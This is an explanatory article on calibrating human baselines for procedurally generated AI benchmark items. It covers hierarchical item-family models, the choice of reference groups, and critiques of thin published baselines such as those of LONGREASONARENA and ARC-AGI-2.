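Six of the nine weights stayed reasonably close to their earlier values, but the three for the trapezium changed a lot. If the earlier weights had been used to predict a 50% success rate on an item with the long trapezium rotation, the prediction would have been off by about 1.5 units, and the true rate would have been about 82%.

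Blum and Holling don't know why this happened. The new figures had an extra line that might have helped people keep track of the trapezium, but the program rotates the trapezium independently of that line. The change from paper to computer doesn't explain it either, since the other rules were hardly affected.

A longer test can't average out this systematic error in a human baseline, because a wrong weight shifts the predicted difficulty of every item with that feature in the same direction.

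### 48 templates in Luxembourg's schools

A much larger trial took place in Luxembourg's national school tests. Sonnleitner and colleagues built 48 templates, half about numbers and half about shapes, and generated 612 items from them for Grades 1, 3 and 5. Many pupils in Luxembourg don't speak the language of instruction at home, so the items rely on pictures and use very few words.

Their approach fell between weak and strong theory. The team started from items that had performed well in earlier years, and teachers and psychologists sorted the features of each item into radicals and incidentals. They could draw on research into how children learn arithmetic for numbers, but relied mainly on teachers' experience for shapes because there was less research. Sonnleitner and colleagues call the results "proto-theories", meaning collections of findings about particular effects that don't amount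 to a full theory of the task.

In one Grade 1 template, children put objects in order of size. The designers expected descending order to be harder than ascending order, because children have to suppress the habit of linking larger objects with larger numbers. They also varied the order in which the objects appeared and the picture around them. The order of appearance made no significant difference, and two difficulty values were enough to describe all 12 items.

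The 35,058 pupils in the study took the main test in 2021 or 2022. Random samples totalling 22,414 of them also worked on a booklet of generated items. Each booklet went to between 365 and 818 pupils, and the team used the main test to put all the booklets on the same scale.

For each template, the researchers started with a separate difficulty for every item. They then let items with the same mathematical features share one value and tested whether this simpler description fitted significantly worse. If it did, they also took the pictures into account, then looked for features they had not thought of. Any item that still didn't fit kept its own value.

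The features accounted for the difficulty of 82.29% of the number items and 64.93% of the shape items, meaning that those items didn't need a difficulty value of their own. These percentages can't be compared with those for figure puzzles, which are shares of the variation in difficulty. They are averages across templates, so a template with 6 items counts as much as one with 48. A simple count of items gives about 80% for numbers and 54% for shapes.

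| | Grade 1 | Grade 3 | Grade 5 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Number items that needed no value of their own | 81% | 70% | 91% |
| Shape items that needed no value of their own | 53% | 51% | 59% |
| Number templates in which the picture mattered | 6 of 7 | 7 of 8 | 2 of 8 |

The test was fairly sensitive. With 600 answers to each of two items, a direct comparison would usually detect a difference of about a third of a Rasch unit, much smaller than Chen and colleagues could detect in most of their engineering generators. However, the simpler description still needed many estimates. The study lists about 165 for 360 number items and about 155 for 252 shape items.

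In six templates, one about numbers and five about shapes, the researchers could not group the items. One of these templates had 48 items, each of which needed its own difficulty value. The three most troublesome shape templates, one in each grade, all dealt with recognising and describing geometric shapes. Sonnleitner and colleagues suggest that this skill may be harder to model than they expected, or that the problem may come from the format, in which pupils pick out one shape with different characteristics.

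The pictures also affected difficulty, although the designers had chosen them as incidentals, using familiar classroom material and screening out anything that seemed culturally sensitive. In Grades 1 and 3, the picture affected difficulty in nearly every number template. For shapes, it affected half of the templates in Grade 1 and a quarter in Grade 5. Usually one particular picture caused the difference. The team found no common theme among these pictures, so a designer could not have predicted the effects with a rule about which pictures to avoid.

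Some radicals also seemed to matter less for older students. The size of the numbers affected difficulty in four Grade 1 templates but not in the Grade 5 template that varied it. Carrying in addition affected difficulty in Grade 3 but not in Grade 5, while borrowing in subtraction affected it in both. Practice is the likely reason, since students make fewer mistakes on a step once it becomes automatic. The grades had different templates, which may explain part of the change, but the pattern suggests that a radical for one group can be an incidental for another.

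Differences between pupils in the same grade support the same conclusion, and these pupils all took the same items. In one template, children added dots to mushrooms until they reached a given total. Girls found this easier than boys did when the total was 10, but not when it was 5. In 11 of the 24 number templates, at least one mathematical feature had a different effect on boys and girls. Some of these results will be false positives, since the team tested many features at the 5% significance threshold, but 11 of 24 is more than chance would normally produce.

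The effects of the pictures differed most often between pupils with and without a migration background, in eight templates for each subject. The language pupils spoke at home made much less difference, so the problem was probably the content of the pictures rather than the few words that came with them.

An evaluator therefore has to estimate the weights from the reference group that the baseline describes. Weights from schoolchildren may not apply to adults, nor those from online volunteers to professional mathematicians. Sonnleitner and colleagues also used the same answers to fit and to evaluate their groupings. They say the essential next step is to generate new items with the same features and check whether the effects reappear.

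### What "hard" means in AI benchmarks

Most AI benchmarks define difficulty by structure, so an item counts as harder if it has a larger grid, a longer text or a deeper chain of reasoning. This is convenient because the generator can calculate it, but it doesn't show how hard people find the items.

Deveci and colleagues acknowledge this limit in ArgGYM. Its higher levels can have longer derivations, more branches, more attacking and defending arguments, more distractors and several goals at once. Models perform worse at these levels. DeepSeek V4.1 Flash completed 57.5% of the tasks in the five lowest levels and 35.0% in the five highest.

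People might well show a similar decline, but nobody can infer its size from the levels. If several of these settings rise together from one level to the next, even testing people at every level wouldn't show which one caused the decline. Embretson found this problem in published matrix puzzles. To estimate each setting's weight separately, an evaluator would have to generate extra items that change one setting and hold the others fixed.

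Malek, Ge and colleagues (2025) make a stronger assumption in *Frontier LLMs Still Struggle with Simple Reasoning Tasks*. Their generators have settings that lengthen the text in a word-counting task, deepen a logical formula, or add cities to a travel plan. They argue that raising these settings makes the tasks more tedious for people but not harder, so a model's failures reveal a weakness in very simple reasoning.

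This is doubtful if difficulty means the chance of getting the item right. Malek and colleagues attribute many of the models' failures to small errors that build up over many steps, and people make small errors too. Someone who slips on 1% of steps will complete a 10-step task correctly about 90% of the time but a 100-step task only about 37% of the time, even though the reasoning in each step is no harder. People can check their work, so the human baseline may fall by less than this, but only a test with people would show how much less.

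Choi and colleagues calibrated their levels on a model instead, but a few developers have used human results directly.

### Choosing the difficulty first

A CAPTCHA is a test that a website uses to tell people from computer programs. It has to be easy for people and different every time, so its designers have a practical reason to predict how hard each new version will be for people. In *Spatial CAPTCHA*, Kharlamova, He and colleagues (2025) designed one that tests spatial reasoning. Its seven task types include imagining a scene from another position and working out how a flat shape folds into a cube.

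Its method works in both directions. It predicts how people will do from the settings, and it also finds settings that should produce a chosen difficulty:

1. **Collect human results.** People solve items with different settings, such as the angle of a rotation or the number of objects in a scene. For each item, the researchers record the share of people who succeed and the average time that successful people take.
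2. **Fit the response times.** For each type of task, they fit a curve that predicts time from the settings. The curve may rise or stay level as a setting such as the rotation angle increases, but it may not fall.
3. **Fit the success rates.** A separate model predicts the middle of the range of success rates for given settings. It also predicts the lower end, to identify settings at which an unusually large number of people fail.
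4. **Combine the two.** The researchers turn times and failure rates into ranks between 0 and 1 and put all types of task on a common scale. The difficulty score is 0.6 times the time rank plus 0.4 times the failure rank.
5. **Run the fit backwards.** To make an item with a given score, the program picks a time rank and a failure rank that combine to that score. It converts them back into a response time and a success rate, then searches for settings whose predictions come close to both.
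6. **Check the result.** The program recalculates the score for the settings it has found. If the score is outside the intended band, or the predictions are too far from the targets, it picks a different pair of ranks and tries again.

The researchers divide the scores into easy, medium and hard, using the same boundaries for every type of task. This improves on counting objects or angles because the scale is based on how people performed. An evaluator could use the same procedure to generate a new test at a chosen level of difficulty for people.

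The score is not a difficulty in the Rasch sense, though, because time rank has a weight of 0.6 and failure rank only 0.4. Suppose the program aims for a score of 0.5. An item with a time rank of 0.7 and a failure rank of 0.2 meets that target (0.42 + 0.08 = 0.5), and it is slow but most people get it right. An item with a time rank of 0.3 and a failure rank of 0.8 also meets it (0.18 + 0.32 = 0.5), but it is quick and many people get it wrong. The two items would have very different baselines.

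People often take longer on items that fewer of them answer correctly, as they did on Blum and Holling's figure puzzles. But in those puzzles, the number of rules in an item predicted response time (a correlation of 0.83) better than success (−0.60). A generator tuned mainly to response time may therefore give less control over the success rate, which a baseline needs. An evaluator could avoid this by giving all the weight to success.

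Kharlamova and colleagues don't report how many people took part in the pilot that produced the fit, or how accurately the fit predicted results on new items. Without those figures, readers can't tell whether people would solve an item aimed at a 90% success rate 90% of the time or 75% of the time.

They report a separate human test in which 60 people tried a subset of 70 items, with 30 seconds for each item. People's accuracy declined gently from easy to hard, with a slope of about 3 percentage points, while the models' accuracy fell steeply. The levels were therefore in the right order for people, but 70 items are too few to measure such a small slope reliably. The designers also wanted a gentle slope, since a website shouldn't turn away people who happen to get a hard item.

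According to the paper's table of metrics, the overall human result of 89.5% is the share of items that at least two out of three people answered correctly. If every person had an 80% chance of answering each item correctly, at least two out of three would succeed about 90% of the time. The average person may therefore have scored closer to 80%, which is the number to compare with a model's score on single attempts.

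### Testing the prediction on new items

The missing check is fairly simple to run. After fitting the weights, the evaluator generates new items, gives them to new people from the same reference group, and compares their results with the predictions. The new items should cover the whole range of settings the evaluator plans to use. A straight line that fits puzzles with three to six clues may predict difficulty poorly at ten clues, where people might switch to pencil and paper or give up.

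As with the GRE volunteers' scores, predictions could correlate highly with the measured difficulties and still be off by a constant amount. The evaluator should therefore also check the average error, both overall and for each feature, because an average over all items could have hidden the collapse of the trapezium weights.

Predictions that are too weak to replace human data can still reduce how much of it evaluators need. In *Items by Design*, Enright, Morley and Sheehan (1999) systematically varied the features of GRE word problems and studied whether knowing those features could reduce the number of people needed to try out each item. The features give a first estimate of an item's difficulty, which a small number of answers then corrects.

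## How can a whole family of items be calibrated at once?

An evaluator can calibrate a whole family by giving people a random sample of its siblings and using their answers to estimate the family's average difficulty and how much difficulty varies among siblings. Both estimates also apply to siblings that nobody has tried, as long as the generator keeps drawing from the same family.

### Three ways to treat siblings

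Suppose an evaluator generates 20 siblings from one template and has 25 people answer each, for a total of 500 answers. The simplest analysis gives all 20 siblings one shared difficulty, as Bejar and colleagues did with their GRE templates. That estimate looks very precise because it uses all 500 answers. But if some siblings are harder than others, it is less precise than it looks, because the evaluator has seen only 20 siblings and another 20 might have been harder.

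The opposite approach is to estimate 20 separate difficulties, treating the items as unrelated. This captures any differences between them, but each estimate rests on only 25 answers and has a standard error (its typical error from chance) of about 0.45 Rasch units. It also gives no difficulty estimate for new siblings, which is a serious drawback when the next run of the evaluation will consist entirely of them.

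Between these extremes, the evaluator can treat the siblings' difficulties as random draws from a family distribution with a mean and a spread. Glas and van der Linden's *Computerized adaptive testing with item cloning* (2003) develops such a model for adaptive tests. In *Calibrating Item Families and Summarizing the Results Using Family Expected Response Functions* (2003), Sinharay, Johnson and Williamson argue that the analysis has to account for the connection between items in the same family.

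| Treatment | Psychometricians' name | What the evaluator estimates | What it gives for a new sibling |
|---|---|---|---|
| One shared difficulty | Identical siblings model | One number per family | The family's difficulty, with no allowance for differences |
| Separate difficulties | Unrelated siblings model | One number per item | Nothing |
| Family distribution | Related siblings model | A mean and a spread per family | A likely difficulty and a range around it |

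The family distribution includes shared difficulty as a special case. Luo and Yang (2024) point out in *Efficiency of computerized adaptive testing with a cognitively designed item bank* that setting every family's spread to zero gives the identical siblings model, and removing the family level gives the unrelated siblings model. An evaluator who estimates the spread therefore doesn't have to decide in advance whether the siblings are isomorphs, because the estimate will be close to zero if they are.

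### What the model needs from the data

Glas and van der Linden's model also covers lucky guesses and how sharply each item separates strong test-takers from weak ones. In its simplest version, it keeps the Rasch formula and adds two lines:

difficulty of a sibling = family mean + the sibling's own deviation

deviations ~ normal distribution with mean 0 and standard deviation s

These lines make the model *hierarchical*, because each item's difficulty now comes from a distribution for its family. The standard deviation s of that distribution is the within-family spread.

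To estimate people's abilities, the evaluator needs each person to answer items from several families. Otherwise, a poor result on one sibling could mean either that the sibling was hard or that the people who answered it were weak. Estimating the family's mean difficulty requires several randomly chosen siblings. Estimating the spread in difficulty also requires more than one person to answer each sibling, because with only one answer per sibling, the evaluator could not tell a hard sibling from an easy one on which someone made a mistake.

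A few siblings per family are not enough to estimate a separate spread for each family reliably. Geerlings, Glas and van der Linden (2011), in *Modeling Rule-Based Item Generation*, had three siblings per family in their main example, so they assumed that all families had the same spread. This assumption makes the estimate more stable, but it can hide a family whose spread is much larger than the others'.

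The model can still estimate an individual sibling's difficulty by combining that sibling's own answers with what is known about the family. Suppose 20 people's answers suggest that a sibling is 0.8 units harder than the family mean, with a standard error of 0.5, and the family's spread is also 0.5. The sibling's own result and the family mean then get equal weight, so the best estimate is 0.4 units above the mean. With 500 answers, the estimate would stay close to the sibling's own result, and with none it would be the family mean.

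Researchers usually fit these models with a Bayesian method called Gibbs sampling. The program starts with rough guesses, then repeatedly redraws each unknown (abilities, sibling difficulties, family means, spread) from values plausible given the data and the current guesses for everything else. After many rounds, the draws give a probable value for each unknown and show how uncertain it is. Geerlings and colleagues discarded the first 20,000 rounds as a warm-up and kept the next 100,000.

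### Adding the generator's settings

Geerlings and colleagues predicted the family mean from the weighted sum of radicals in the linear logistic test model and attributed the random deviations around it to the incidentals. Each answer then helps to estimate the weight of every radical in the item, so data from one family improve the estimates for others. *Optimal test design with rule-based item generation* extends this with methods for assembling a test on the fly from calibrated families, or directly from calibrated features, without calibrating individual items.

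Geerlings and colleagues applied their model to a non-verbal intelligence test that 1,350 children aged 6 to 14 had taken. Its items were figure analogies like those of Blum and Holling, in 11 families of three. They first gave each family the mean that best fitted the answers. They then tried to predict the means of ten families from two radicals, the number of changes made to the first figure and the number of elements in it.

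Both radicals made items harder, but they were not enough. The predictions were clearly wrong for four families. Two families with identical counts, which should have been equally hard, turned out to be roughly 1.5 Rasch units apart. (The study uses a slightly different scale, and the figures here are approximate conversions.)

The poor predictions also inflated the spread, from roughly 0.6 Rasch units when the family means were estimated freely to roughly 0.9 when they were predicted from the two radicals. Both analyses used the same children's answers, so the increase came from misplaced family means. An evaluator who saw only the second figure might attribute the extra spread to the incidentals, when the fault was in the list of radicals.

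Even at 0.6, siblings are far from perfect isomorphs. A child with a 50% chance of solving a typical sibling would have about a 35% chance of solving one a standard deviation harder. The 0.6 estimate has a plausible range of about 0.4 to 0.8 and may be somewhat too high. Children unexpectedly failed five items, each the first in its family and among the first that most children saw. Geerlings and colleagues think the children were still warming up. If so, part of the apparent difference between siblings came from when the children saw them.

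A natural repair is to let families deviate from their predictions too. Cho, Boeck and colleagues (2014), in *Additive Multilevel Item Structure Models with Random Residuals*, include random deviations at both levels:

difficulty = constant + (weight 1 × count 1) + … + family deviation + sibling deviation

This matters to an evaluator who turns up the settings because models have started to solve everything. Suppose family deviations have a standard deviation of 0.7 and sibling deviations one of 0.5. For a new sibling from a family that people have already tried, only the sibling deviation applies, and if the predicted success rate is 50%, the true rate is between 38% and 62% for about two-thirds of siblings. For a sibling from a new family, both deviations apply, with a combined standard deviation of 0.86 (the square root of 0.7² + 0.5²), and the range widens to between 30% and 70%. Only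 answers from people can remove the error from the family deviation, because all siblings in the new family share it and drawing more of them doesn't average it out.

### The average success rate over a family

A human baseline is a success rate, so the evaluator still has to convert the mean and the spread into the chance that a person of a given ability solves a sibling drawn at random from the family. *An Application of a Bayesian Hierarchical Model for Item Family Calibration*, a 2003 report by Sinharay, Johnson and Williamson, introduced the name *family expected response function* for this chance. The function adapts Charles Lewis's earlier "expected response functions", which *Dealing With Uncertainty About Item Parameters* describes as averaging a person's chance of success over all the plausible difficulties of a single item. The family version averages over siblings instead.

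No simple exact formula exists for a Rasch family whose difficulties follow a normal distribution, but a good approximation takes only a few steps:

1. The Rasch curve is almost the same as the curve one would get if a person solved an item whenever their ability exceeded its difficulty plus some random luck, where the luck has a normal distribution with a standard deviation of 1.7.
2. Drawing a sibling at random adds a second, independent source of luck, with standard deviation s.
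3. The variances of independent sources add up, so the total variance rises from 1.7² = 2.89 to 2.89 + s².
4. The standard deviation therefore grows by a factor of √(1 + s²/2.89), which is √(1 + 0.346 s²).
5. Dividing the gap between ability and difficulty by this factor gives the flatter curve for the whole family.

So, writing logistic(x) for 1 / (1 + exp(−x)):

average chance of success ≈ logistic((ability − family mean) / √(1 + 0.346 s²))

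If a person's ability is one unit above the family mean and the family has a spread of 1, the divisor is √1.346, or about 1.16, so the person's average chance of success is logistic(0.86), or about 70%. The same person would have a 73% chance on a sibling exactly at the family mean. The average is slightly lower because a sibling one standard deviation harder lowers the chance by 23 percentage points, while one that much easier raises it by only 15.

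This table repeats the calculation for smaller spreads:

| Within-family spread | Sibling one standard deviation harder | Sibling at the mean | Sibling one standard deviation easier | Average over all siblings |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 73% | 73% | 73% | 73% |
| 0.25 | 68% | 73% | 78% | 73% |
| 0.5 | 62% | 73% | 82% | 72% |
| 1 | 50% | 73% | 88% | 70% |

The values in the last column barely change, even though the person's chance in the bottom row ranges from about 50% on some siblings to nearly 100% on others. That chance has a standard deviation of about 18 percentage points between siblings. Over 25 siblings drawn at random, the easier and harder ones mostly cancel out, and the standard deviation of the person's average chance falls to 18/√25, or less than 4 points. An evaluator can therefore trust a family average without being able to trust any single sibling.

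The cancelling depends on drawing siblings at random. However many people helped to calibrate it, the family average is a poor baseline if an evaluator gives every model the same sibling or picks the siblings that look most interesting.

The same method also accounts for differences in ability within the reference group. If abilities in the group are normally distributed, the evaluator adds their variance to s² and uses the group's average ability. For a group with an average ability of 1 and a standard deviation of 1, a family with a spread of 1 has a baseline of about 68%.

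If a random sample of the reference group answers a random sample of siblings, the share of correct answers estimates the baseline without a formula. The evaluator needs the model to estimate how far off that share might be, to compare families that different people tried, or to apply the results to a group with a different average ability. For tasks that give partial credit, as many AI evaluations do, *Calibration of Polytomous Item Families Using Bayesian Hierarchical Modeling* (Johnson and Sinharay, 2003) extends the method from the chance of success to the expected score.

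### What it costs to ignore the spread

Giving each family one shared difficulty is simpler, and it often does little damage to people's scores. Lathrop and Cheng (2016), in *Item Cloning Variation and the Impact on the Parameters of Response Models*, compared four models in simulations and found that the choice of model made little difference to estimates of people's ability. But when a model left out variation between siblings, its estimates of other item values had predictable errors.

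A human baseline mostly describes items, so this result is less reassuring for evaluators than for examination boards. In the worked example, with a spread of 1, the person of ability 1 solves about 70% of siblings. A scorer who assumes that every sibling has the family's mean difficulty would read 70% off the ordinary Rasch curve and estimate the person's ability at about 0.85. A longer test wouldn't correct this, because the person would still solve about 70% of the items. Someone whose ability is below the family mean would be scored too high for the same reason, so scores shift towards the family mean. With a spread of 0.5, the person of ability 1 would score 0.96, an error that hardly matters.

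Bejar and colleagues found no such error on average in their simulation, but the two results are compatible. Errors in opposite directions cancel when averaged over strong and weak test-takers. Their test was also adaptive, so it tended to give people questions near their own level, where the steep and flat curves both give 50%. Neither of these reduces the error when an evaluator gives a fixed set of easy puzzles to a strong group.

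Luo and Yang measured the loss of precision by simulating 300 items in 30 families. They had 1,000 simulated people answer every item and estimated the difficulties in five ways. They then ran an adaptive test with each set of difficulties and compared the ability estimates with the true abilities, which had a standard deviation of 1. The table shows the typical error (root mean square error) after 30 questions. Luo and Yang describe their conditions by the share of variation in difficulty that the generator's settings explain, and the first column gives the corresponding within-family spread.

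| Within-family spread | Variation explained by settings | Error with separate difficulties | Error with one difficulty per family | Error with difficulties predicted from settings |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1.22 | 60% | 0.354 | 0.431 | 0.446 |
| 0.98 | 70% | 0.355 | 0.405 | 0.418 |
| 0.75 | 80% | 0.353 | 0.382 | 0.392 |
| 0.50 | 90% | 0.354 | 0.366 | 0.367 |

With a spread of 0.5, using a shared difficulty loses almost no accuracy. Predicting the difficulties from the settings is only slightly worse than estimating one for each family, but Luo and Yang built their simulated families so that the settings fully explained the family means, apart from chance. The children's figure analogies show that this assumption can be too optimistic.

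Luo and Yang conclude that a test using predicted difficulties needs only a few more questions for the same precision, but the number depends on how good the predictions are. By their fitted curve, the test needs about 2 extra questions when the settings explain 90% of the variation in difficulty, 6 at 80%, 11 at 70% and 19 at 60%. About 60% is the best anyone has achieved for abstract reasoning puzzles, and adding 19 questions would nearly double the length of the comparison test, which has only about 22.

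The related siblings model did exactly as well as separate difficulties in this simulation because every item had 1,000 answers, so the rest of the family added nothing. But when evaluators generate new siblings, those items have no answers at all, so evaluators can't get the low errors in the third column and have to choose between the other two.

The Georgia Tech thesis *Modeling The Variability of Automatically Generated Items* also used a simulation to compare known item values with recalibration. It concludes that calibrating new items can be simpler when high-quality estimates already exist for the template and the effects of its incidentals. It found that the best model depends on how similar the siblings are, so it makes sense to measure their spread before choosing one.

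### How to spread people over siblings

An evaluator who can collect a fixed number of answers has to choose between many siblings with few people each and few siblings with many people each. Geerlings and colleagues simulated this choice with 500 or 1,000 people, 8 or 16 families, and 10 or 20 siblings in each family. Every simulated person answered one sibling from each family. Using 20 siblings instead of 10 made the estimates of the family means more consistent in every comparison, even though each sibling had half as many answers. With 8 families and 500 people, the average error of the family means fell from 0.114 to 0.103, while the error for individual siblings rose from 0.205 to 0.220. In the largest design, the average error rose slightly, from 0.052 to 0.056, so the gain beyond ten siblings is modest.

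It is larger for an evaluator who starts with fewer. The next table shows a rough calculation for one family with a spread of 0.5 and 500 answers in total. The calculation assumes that people get about 72% right and that their abilities are known from other items.

| Siblings | People per sibling | Standard error of the family mean | Standard error of the spread |
|---|---|---|---|
| 5 | 100 | 0.24 | 0.21 |
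| 10 | 50 | 0.19 | 0.16 |
| 25 | 20 | 0.14 | 0.14 |
| 50 | 10 | 0.12 | 0.15 |
| 250 | 2 | 0.10 | 0.25 |

Spreading the answers over more siblings keeps improving the estimate of the family mean. The estimate of how much siblings vary in difficulty is best at around 20 people per sibling and gets worse with fewer, because with two people per sibling most of the visible variation is luck. About 25 siblings with 20 people each is a sensible compromise. An evaluator who assumed all siblings were equally difficult would report a standard error of 0.10 in every row, which is less than half the true figure in the top row.

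The evaluator can also choose who sees which siblings. Jahn, Jendryczko and Nussbeck (2026), in *Automatic Item Generation Measurement Models Respecting the Stochastic Sampling Space*, distinguish designs in which everyone sees the same siblings from designs in which each person gets their own set. Shared siblings are easy to compare with one another, but the evaluator can only cover as many as one person will complete. Individual sets cover much more of the family. Jahn and colleagues propose a statistical model for each design and show how to use the two together.

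### A procedure for evaluators

These results suggest the following steps for an evaluator who wants to reuse a human baseline:

1. Fix the generator's version and settings, and save the seed and the value of every slot for each item. Any later change to the template or the settings creates a new family.
2. Draw about 25 siblings from each family at random. Don't replace the ones that look odd, unless the generator will reject such items in every future run as well. A small family, such as the 12 siblings of the map template, can go into the test whole.
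3. Give each person one sibling from each of several families, choosing the sibling at random and shuffling the order. The shuffling prevents a warm-up effect like the one in the children's test from passing for a difference between siblings.
4. Fit the hierarchical model and record each family's mean and spread with their standard errors. If there are fewer than about ten siblings per family, use one spread for all families and say so.
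5. Plot the siblings' difficulties for every family with a wide spread. The model assumes a single hump. Two clusters usually mean that a slot is acting as a radical, as "left" and "right" did in the velocity problems, where a gap of 1.3 units would produce a spread of about 0.65 by itself. Split such a family, or add the slot to the model as a radical.
6. Drop a family if its spread stays wide and nobody can find the cause, or keep it only for comparisons that use many random siblings. A spread of 0.25 moves a typical sibling by about 5 percentage points and a spread of 0.5 by about 10, so the limit depends on how many siblings each run will use.
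7. Calculate the baseline as the average success rate over the family, and publish the spread with it.
8. Test people again whenever the generator changes.

In step 6, keeping only the families with the smallest spread could weaken protection against memorised answers. Geerlings and colleagues warn of this trade-off, because incidentals are there to make siblings look different enough that nobody can answer one by remembering another. A template that changes only a name, for example, would have almost no spread but would offer little such protection.

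The recheck in step 8 can be smaller than the original study, but not by much. With 25 old siblings, 25 new ones and 20 people for each, the difference between the two family means has a standard error of about 0.2 Rasch units, so a shift of half a unit would be statistically significant only about 70% of the time. The new participants should also answer some siblings from families that have not changed, since a stronger group would otherwise make it look as if the generator had started producing easier items. *A Framework for the Pre-Calibration of Automatically Generated Items* offers a model designed for this kind of check, whose mean and variance measure the quality of the generator itself.

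## Which people should be tested, and under what conditions?

"Human level" is meaningful only when we specify which humans. In a hypothetical example, a typical sibling task has a difficulty of 0, and a model solves 70% of the tasks in the family.

| Reference group | Average ability | Chance on a typical sibling | Question the comparison answers |
|---|---|---|---|
| General public | −0.5 | 38% | Can the model do what most adults can do? |
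| Students of the subject | 0.5 | 62% | Has it reached a known stage of education? |
| Trained practitioners | 1.2 | 77% | Could it do routine work in the field? |
| Experts | 2 | 88% | Could practitioners go to it for advice? |
| Best performer | 3 | 95% | Is it better than everyone who took the test? |

If a model scores higher than students but lower than practitioners, it can accurately be described as above or below human level, depending on which group is the baseline. The evaluator should therefore choose the group before seeing the model's score.

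For general claims about intelligence, *Measuring Progress Toward AGI* (Burnell, Yamamori and colleagues, 2026) proposes testing a demographically representative sample of adults with at least an upper secondary education. The sample is meant to cover the full range of human ability, but with people whose knowledge has had time to develop. The paper proposes reporting the percentage of the sample that an AI system outperforms.

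A representative sample is harder to get than a large one. *From Human-Level AI Tales to AI Leveling Human Scales* (Romero, Martínez-Plumed and colleagues, 2026) uses results from nearly 97,000 people in 199 countries who took ICAR, a free reasoning test. Their average age was 26, most were students, and about three-quarters lived in the United States. Another 97,000 people recruited the same way would have the same bias.

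Students are easier to define. *An evidence-guided reinforcement learning method to improve psychiatric reasoning* (2026) tested 300 senior medical students in Shandong, all with formal training in psychiatry, on questions from the 1,737-item test that the models took. The researchers randomly assigned each question to six students, who answered independently, so each student answered about 35 questions. The same arrangement would suit procedurally generated items.

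Practitioners and experts are a sensible reference group for tasks that people do professionally, but nobody solves seating puzzles, or most other generated tasks, for a living. The closest thing to an expert may be someone who has practised the template, so the definition of the group must include how much practice its members have had.

The best performer's score is a poor reference point because it depends on how many people take the test. If abilities in a group have a mean of 0 and a standard deviation of 1, the best of 5 people averages about 1.2, and the best of 100 about 2.5. Their chances of solving a typical sibling are 76% and 92%. Burnell and colleagues also point out that the uncertainty of a maximum is difficult to quantify.

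Some baselines count an item as solved by humans if only a few people solved it. *ARC-AGI-2 human baseline surpassed* explains that the "100%" human figure for the puzzle benchmark ARC-AGI-2 means that at least two people solved at least part of each task. On the 120 tasks behind the public leaderboard, roughly nine or ten people tried each task and an average of about 4.8 succeeded, so a typical participant solved about half of the tasks they tried. The 100% figure shows that the tasks are solvable, but a single model's score should be compared with the typical participant's.

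### Thin baselines

Wei, Paskov and colleagues (2025), in *Position*, drew on the literature on measurement and AI evaluation to write a checklist of recommendations for human baselines, then used it to review 115 published baselines. They conclude that existing methods are neither rigorous enough nor documented well enough to measure differences between people and models robustly, although developers often claim "super-human" performance. Romero and colleagues, who include Wei, say the main pitfalls are small or convenience samples, different test sets for people and models, and missing estimates of uncertainty. An evaluator who generates new items for each run gives people and models different test sets by design.

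Ding, Ma and colleagues (2025) call the human baseline in *LONGREASONARENA* preliminary, and it is typical of thin baselines. In their benchmark, models carry out algorithms step by step on generated inputs. The number of lines of code a reference program executes to reach the answer determines which of three levels a question belongs to. Seven computer science students volunteered to try 20 questions from the lowest level. They got 75% right and took about four minutes per question.

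If each question got one answer, the students got 15 of 20 correct, and the 95% confidence interval runs from about 53% to 89%. Eight of the 14 models on that level scored within this interval, from Claude Sonnet 4.5 at 54.3% to GPT-5 at 84.2%. The baseline therefore doesn't show whether any of these eight models was better or worse than the students.

The conditions differed too. The students could look up solutions and use computational tools, but not run code to solve the whole problem, while the models had to reason their way to an answer in a single turn. A typical item at this level executes about 1,200 lines. Tracing them all in four minutes would mean reading five lines a second, which nobody can do, so the students must have relied on shortcuts or tools unless their questions were unusually short. Ding and colleagues had also discarded problems that GPT-5 or Claude Opus 4.5 solved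 five times out of five at the highest level, but not problems that people found easy, so the selection favours people.

The 75% also does not carry over to the higher levels. A typical Level 3 item takes about 184,000 lines, so a person tracing one line per second would need 51 hours to finish it. GPT-5 scored 27.8% at that level, and readers have no human score to compare it with.

Better statistics can show how uncertain a small sample's results are, but they can't make up for the missing data. *Watson & Holmes* (2026) compares models with five people on 37 questions. Its best estimate puts GPT-5 at the 98th percentile of human performance. Five people are too few to measure a 98th percentile directly, so the estimate depends on an assumption about how scores are distributed. After allowing for the small samples of people and questions and for variation between runs, the researchers are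 95% confident only that GPT-5 is at the 86th percentile or higher. Both figures apply only to the population those five people represent.

Good reporting would at least disclose such limits. *STREAM (ChemBio)* asks developers to state how many people took part, what qualifications they had, how the developers recruited them, and what resources they could use. Developers who summarise human results differently from the model's must justify the choice. Those without a human baseline must explain why and offer another reference point, such as expert judgement. For generated items, the report should also include the generator's version and settings, and how many sibling items each person saw and in what order.

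### Extending a baseline to a wider group

An evaluator who has tested students may want to say something about adults in general. Romero and colleagues try to go all the way to the world population, using language models to make the adjustment. Their method has four main steps:

1. **Collect human results.** They take text-only items with known success rates from five sources, including ICAR, the school tests PISA and TIMSS, and UK Biobank, a health study of middle-aged Britons.
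2. **Label each item.** A language model rates what the item demands on 18 scales, such as logical reasoning or attention, from level 0 to level 5 and above.
3. **Estimate the world's success rate.** Another prompt describes the item, the people who took it and how many succeeded. It then asks what share of the world population would succeed under similar conditions, given differences in age, schooling, health and forgetting.
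4. **Convert the rate to a level.** The formula is level = −log_B(success rate). If the base B is 10, an item that one person in 10 can solve is at level 1, and one that one person in 100 can solve is at level 2. The researchers estimate a separate base for each kind of demand, so that a level has the same meaning on every scale.

On a scale based on the world population, an AI system's level would correspond to a share of humanity. Romero and colleagues compare the world population to the metre, a unit people agree on and can then use to measure anyone. They acknowledge that it is a lower standard than it sounds, since it includes babies and people with cognitive decline.

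The method depends on how well language models can predict differences in success rates between groups. To test this, the researchers gave them the results of a subgroup, such as women or one country's pupils, and asked for the rate in the full sample. On ICAR, the five models' estimates were off by 3.0 to 4.3 percentage points on average, compared with 6.8 points when the subgroup's own rate was used without adjustment.

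On TIMSS, the models mostly did not improve on the unadjusted rate. Their estimates were off by 12 to 16 points, compared with 13 for the unadjusted rate, and ranked the items less accurately. The estimates had a correlation of about 0.59 with the real results in a group of countries that included the United States, England and Australia, but only about 0.02 in a group that included Singapore, Finland, Egypt and Indonesia. This is a serious problem for a scale based on the world population, because most people live outside the English-speaking countries where the method worked best.

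This task was also easier than the real one, because every subgroup was part of the sample whose rate the model had to estimate. Nobody has given these tests to a representative sample of humanity, so nobody can check the world estimates. The models' estimates also vary widely, so an evaluator could get a very different baseline by switching models. For TIMSS, DeepSeek's world estimates differed from the pupils' actual results by 9 points on average, while those of the other four models differed by 43 to 45.

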